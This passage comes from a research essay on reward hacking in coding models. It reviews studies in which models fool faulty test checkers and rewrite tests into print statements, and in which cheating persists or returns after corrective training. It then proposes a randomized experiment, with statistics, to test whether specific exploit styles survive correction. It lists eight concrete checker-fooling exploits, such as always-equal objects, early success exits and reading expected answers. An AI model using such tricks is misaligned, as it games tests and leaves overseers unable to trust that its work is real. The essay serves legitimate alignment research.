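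Beigi and colleagues also tested what the model knew about the cheating. They showed it programs that passed the faulty tests without solving the problem, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other models graded the replies. Before correction, the model did well on all three questions for 74% of the programs. During correction, this share stayed above 70% even as the cheating almost disappeared. An honest model did well on only about 15%, so most of this understanding had come from the reward training and had survived the correction.

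The correction reduced the model's tendency to cheat but left its knowledge of the cheats largely intact. That knowledge is general, though. The researchers showed the model each cheat and asked about it, so the model had to recognize a trick rather than produce one from memory. It could also explain how an always-equal object fools a test without remembering any arbitrary habit that went with the cheat.

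Another group of copies shows how easily a reward hacker changes its methods. Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes and left one open. After 60 steps, the model used the open loophole in 61% of its programs when it was the always-equal object, 54% when it was the configuration file, and 49% when it was the early exit. In each case, the open loophole accounted for 85–91% of all the cheating. These copies had not been corrected. The corrected copy got all three loopholes back at once, and only its overall rate of cheating was reported for the rebound, so it is unclear whether the model went back to the trick it had favored before.

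Cheating can also return in a new form even when nobody has corrected it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their programs. For about the first ten training steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They then stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems without cheating, with little success. After about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This happened in all five runs of each model.

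The later cheating had lost the most noticeable feature of the earlier attempts because that feature had never been rewarded. If a model is trained out of reward hacking and then relearns it through reward, it could likewise use whichever exploit the new tests make easiest, regardless of what its weights had retained.

A model trained on one cheat can also start using another that nobody taught it. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle where the cheat was to tamper with the checking file. The models then began to hardcode answers to the visible tests in ordinary programming problems. In one Qwen model, the rate of hardcoding rose from 3% to 38%. Because untaught cheats can appear this way, even a full record of which trick returned in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues would need to be compared with a control model.

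## How could the test be run on a corrected reward hacker?

Nobody seems to have run the full test on a reward hacker, but most of the parts already exist, and the experiment proposed here combines them. A tester teaches 16 copies of a model to cheat, rolling a die to choose each copy's method, and then corrects them all. The tester then retrains all 16 on a cheat that none of them has used and counts how many go back to their old one.

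### The procedure

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a library of programming problems called djinn. It covers 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty checker, a test program that accepts that exploit and none of the others. The tester could use these eight:

- return an object that counts as equal to anything
- end the test run early with a success signal
- mark every test as skipped, which the checker counts as a pass
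- read the expected answers from a file that the checker writes
- issue a warning, which the checker takes as a sign of success
- change a system setting that turns the checks off
- return a particular error code that the checker mistakes for a correct result
- accept an extra input through which the checker hands over the expected answer

The eight should be about equally easy, because a difficult exploit might fail to return even if it had survived. EleutherAI's model took up four other exploits later than the rest, so this list omits them. The ninth style, for relearning, is hardcoding. The experiment then has five steps:

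1. **Draw.** Roll an eight-sided die for each of the 16 copies to choose its style. Separately, draw a phrase for each copy, using two random words from a list of a thousand.
2. **Teach.** Fine-tune each copy on programs that use its style and include its phrase as a comment.
3. **Correct.** Train all the copies on the same honest solutions until neither the style nor the phrase appears in 300 programs from any of them, which is usually enough to detect a rate of 1%.
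4. **Relearn.** Train all the copies on the same hardcoding examples, written by people or by an unrelated model, with none of the phrases in them.
5. **Score.** Give all the copies the same new problems, with a checker that accepts any of the eight styles but hides the expected answers, so that hardcoding fails. Graders who do not know the draw record which style each copy uses.

Each Djinn problem contains a hint about one exploit. For scoring, the tester would have to replace that hint with a description of all eight exploits, in random order. Every copy is then told about all the exploits, so a match shows that a preference for one of them survived. The phrase tests memory more directly, since nothing in the problems mentions it.

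Fine-tuning is probably the easiest way to teach the cheats. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn cheating through reward training unless the prompt asked them to cheat. The choice of model also matters, because a model that rarely cheats unprompted might never show which style it prefers. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS-20B cheated in about 25% of cases on 13 new kinds without being asked, while a Qwen model cheated in fewer than 5%.

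### What each choice excludes

The die roll matters because GPT-OSS-20B readily uses new exploits. Suppose any copy that starts to cheat tends to end the test run early. If the tester had taught all 16 copies that exploit, all 16 would seem to return to it. With random assignment, only the copies that drew it, about two, would match.

Shared defaults of this kind can be very strong. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For 14 of these patterns, the researchers measured how often the model produced each one before reward training and how often the judge accepted it. At least one pattern took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the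 highest product of the two rates.

Lyu and colleagues also come closest to the proposed random assignment. They randomly sorted the 14 patterns into three groups, planted the groups in the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%, and rotated the amounts between runs. The proposed test needs one random draw per model, but He and colleagues drew the hint type separately for each question, so one model learned all four types.

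Random assignment also makes Deeb and Roger's definition of removal easier to apply. The die roll contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and if the corrective training removed the style completely, the corrected weights contain none of those bits.

The relearning data contains only the ninth style, hardcoding, so a copy that returned to its original exploit could not be imitating an example in that data. Subtler clues couldn't explain why different copies returned to different exploits either, because all 16 relearn from the same data. If the hardcoding examples happened to suggest skipping tests, they would push every copy towards skipping tests, whichever exploit it had drawn.

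Having an unrelated author write the relearning examples makes subliminal learning much less likely. The risk would be greatest if each cheating copy wrote the examples for its own corrected version. In EleutherAI's experiments with prompts, text from a related model had a larger effect. A model cheated in 18.6% of attempts when its reasoning began with 100 words from a cheating model descended from the same original, and in 3.8% when the text came from a cheating model of another family. These experiments measured the influence of visible text on a single answer, so they are only indirect evidence about training data.

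Much of the grading could be automatic. The tester runs each program against the eight checkers, and a program that passes only the third has used the third style. A stricter checker that none of the tricks can fool identifies honest solutions. Some programs will still need a reader, because a faulty checker may also pass an honest program with a bug. A language model could do part of this reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found one highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. People should check a sample without knowing the draw, as two annotators did for Lyu and colleagues. The annotators' labels agreed with the automatic ones on all 150 answers.

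### How many matches are enough

If nothing about the old style survived, each copy has one chance in eight of matching its draw, so the tester should expect two matches among 16. The probability of k or more matches is

P(k or more) = Σ C(16, j) × (1/8)ʲ × (7/8)¹⁶⁻ʲ, for j from k to 16,

where C(16, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies from 16. For eight or more matches, this gives about 0.0003.

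The die rolls were fair and independent, so each returned style had a one in eight chance of matching the one the die had chosen. The calculation therefore holds even if some styles are more popular than others after relearning, or if the copies don't behave independently.

The table also shows how often the experiment would succeed if the old style did survive and returned in 30% or 60% of the copies. It assumes that the other copies show no recognizable style.

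| Matches required | Chance if nothing survived | Chance if 30% return | Chance if 60% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1% | 55% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 34% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 7% | 86% |

Eight matches among 16 copies would be very strong evidence, but a test that required eight would usually miss a style that returns in only 30% of copies. Requiring six is more reasonable. Fewer than six matches would not show that the corrections had worked, and a tester who expects the style to return rarely needs more copies.

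Some copies will probably hardcode when they can and otherwise write honest programs, so the tester needs a rule for deciding whether a style has returned. The tester could take 200 programs from each copy and count a style as returned if it is the most common of the eight and appears in at least ten programs. If styles tie for most common, or the top style appears in fewer than ten programs, the copy has no recognizable style. It stays in the total of 16 and counts as a failure to match, which can only lower the chance of a false result.

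The tester has to set the rule for counting matches before relearning begins. Suppose four copies return to their old style, which counts as a match, four return to a different style, and eight return to none. Four or more matches would occur by chance 13% of the time among all 16 copies, but only 1.1% of the time among the eight that returned to some style. Either calculation is valid if the tester chose it beforehand, but a tester who sees both results first will be tempted to report the second. It would be worse to count a match whenever the old style appears at all, because a copy that tries four of the eight exploits would then have a 50% chance of matching by luck.

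The phrases need less arithmetic because each comes from a million possibilities, and the 15 copies that never learned it serve as controls. If even one copy repeatedly writes its own phrase, the tester should first search the relearning data for it. If it isn't there, the best explanation is that the phrase survived. If no phrase appears, the tester can still measure each phrase's exposure.

### Measuring speed and details together

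The tester can save each copy at several points during relearning, say after 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, and score it each time. This gives a dose curve, which shows how soon a copy starts to cheat and which style it uses at each stage.

Measurements should be close together early in relearning, with some in the middle. He et al. measured only once before 2,000 relearning examples, at 500. The model corrected by supervised fine-tuning had an exploit rate of only 7.5% at that point, so almost all of the rise to 35.5% happened between 500 and 2,000 examples, where they took no measurements. EleutherAI spaced its saved models more evenly on a logarithmic scale, at steps such as 1, 5, 14, 27, 53 and 145.

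A dose curve could reveal a detail that appears only briefly, which someone who tested only at the end would miss. For example, nine copies might use their old style after 100 examples but only three after 3,000, because most have settled on the early exit by then.

But measuring five times also gives five chances of a false positive. If six matches at any point counted as success, the chance of success with nothing surviving could be as high as 5%. The tester should therefore choose one amount of retraining in advance, such as 300 examples, for the main result and use the other measurements to show how relearning progressed. The tester should also score the model before retraining, to confirm that the old styles had disappeared.

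Measuring speed also requires many copies. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) repeated the same reward training with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a computer's random choices, and recorded when at least half of a model's programs were cheats. The median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 23.5% on average, although only chance separated the two groups.

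### When nobody planted the cheat

A company that discovers a natural reward hacker has no die roll to compare with. If it saved copies of the model from before the correction, it can use them to list the model's habits, including its exploits, variable names and comments. It has to finish the list before the model relearns to reward hack.

Training records can show unexpectedly specific habits. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that were supposed to repair or write software but found existing solutions instead. One took the fix from the project's history, another copied working code from a folder of build files, and a third got it from a parallel source folder.

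The list should cover several saved copies, because habits change during training. In three of the runs where Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300. A company that looked only at the last copy before correction could mistake the return of an earlier habit for something new.

The company also needs to know how common each habit is, which it can estimate from sibling runs that repeat the original training with different random seeds. If "tides permitting" appears in none of 20 siblings, its true rate is probably below 14%. That bound is much weaker than one in a million, so a natural phrase needs more siblings or other independent habits to support it.

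Several recent studies have kept records that could help:

- Lyu and colleagues cataloged which of 14 patterns each of their 36 runs exploited first. This is the nearest thing to a catalog of exploit styles across training runs of a language model. Since the starting model and the judge largely determined the winner, siblings will often share an exploit, which makes it a poor detail to look for.
- Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs of reward training on programming problems, step by step. They sorted programs only into correct, hacking and other, and used two loopholes, so their records say more about timing than style.
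- *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) used reward training to find unfair ways of scoring in an ice-hockey video game. It repeated the basic training 20 times with different seeds and recorded each run's average shot position and most common type of shot.
- *Terminal Wrench* (2026) sorts 3,632 exploits by type. They come from agents that researchers had told to look for shortcuts, so the counts don't show how often training produces each type. The categories could still give graders a starting list.

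A version of the matching test also works with siblings. Suppose eight of them learned to cheat and developed different habits. The company corrects all eight and retrains them on the same hardcoding examples. Graders then receive eight sets of programs from before correction and eight from after relearning, both in random order, and try to match the two sets from each sibling. Graders who guessed would get one pair right on average, and four or more right about 2% of the time. The random seeds replace the die, and nobody has to decide in advance which habits matter.

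The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each run by Deng and colleagues took about 28 hours on one processor, with models of at most 4 billion parameters. Repeating the training of a much larger commercial model even eight times would rarely be practical, so a company might repeat only the stage in which the cheating began.

### Limits of the experiment

A planted style, which a copy learned from a few hundred examples, may be easier to remove than a natural one that a model practiced through weeks of reward training. Similarly, the random birthdays often came back less fully than facts from pretraining. The company would therefore have good reason to worry about natural styles if the planted ones return, but a failure to return would be much weaker evidence that the natural ones are gone. A tester could check whether longer practice makes a style harder to remove by giving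 a second group of 16 copies a long period of reward training on their assigned exploits before correcting them.

Relearning on cheating data may also create new faults. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites work in which training on minor hacks sometimes led to unrelated harmful behavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* cites Anthropic's finding that models which learned to hack during the company's own reward training became broadly misaligned. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two models trained on many hackable programming tasks cheated in some new situations without becoming severely misaligned.

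A company should therefore run the test on copies it will never release. It should also run the same correction and relearning on a few copies that never learned any of the eight exploits, to see how much harm the hardcoding examples cause by themselves.
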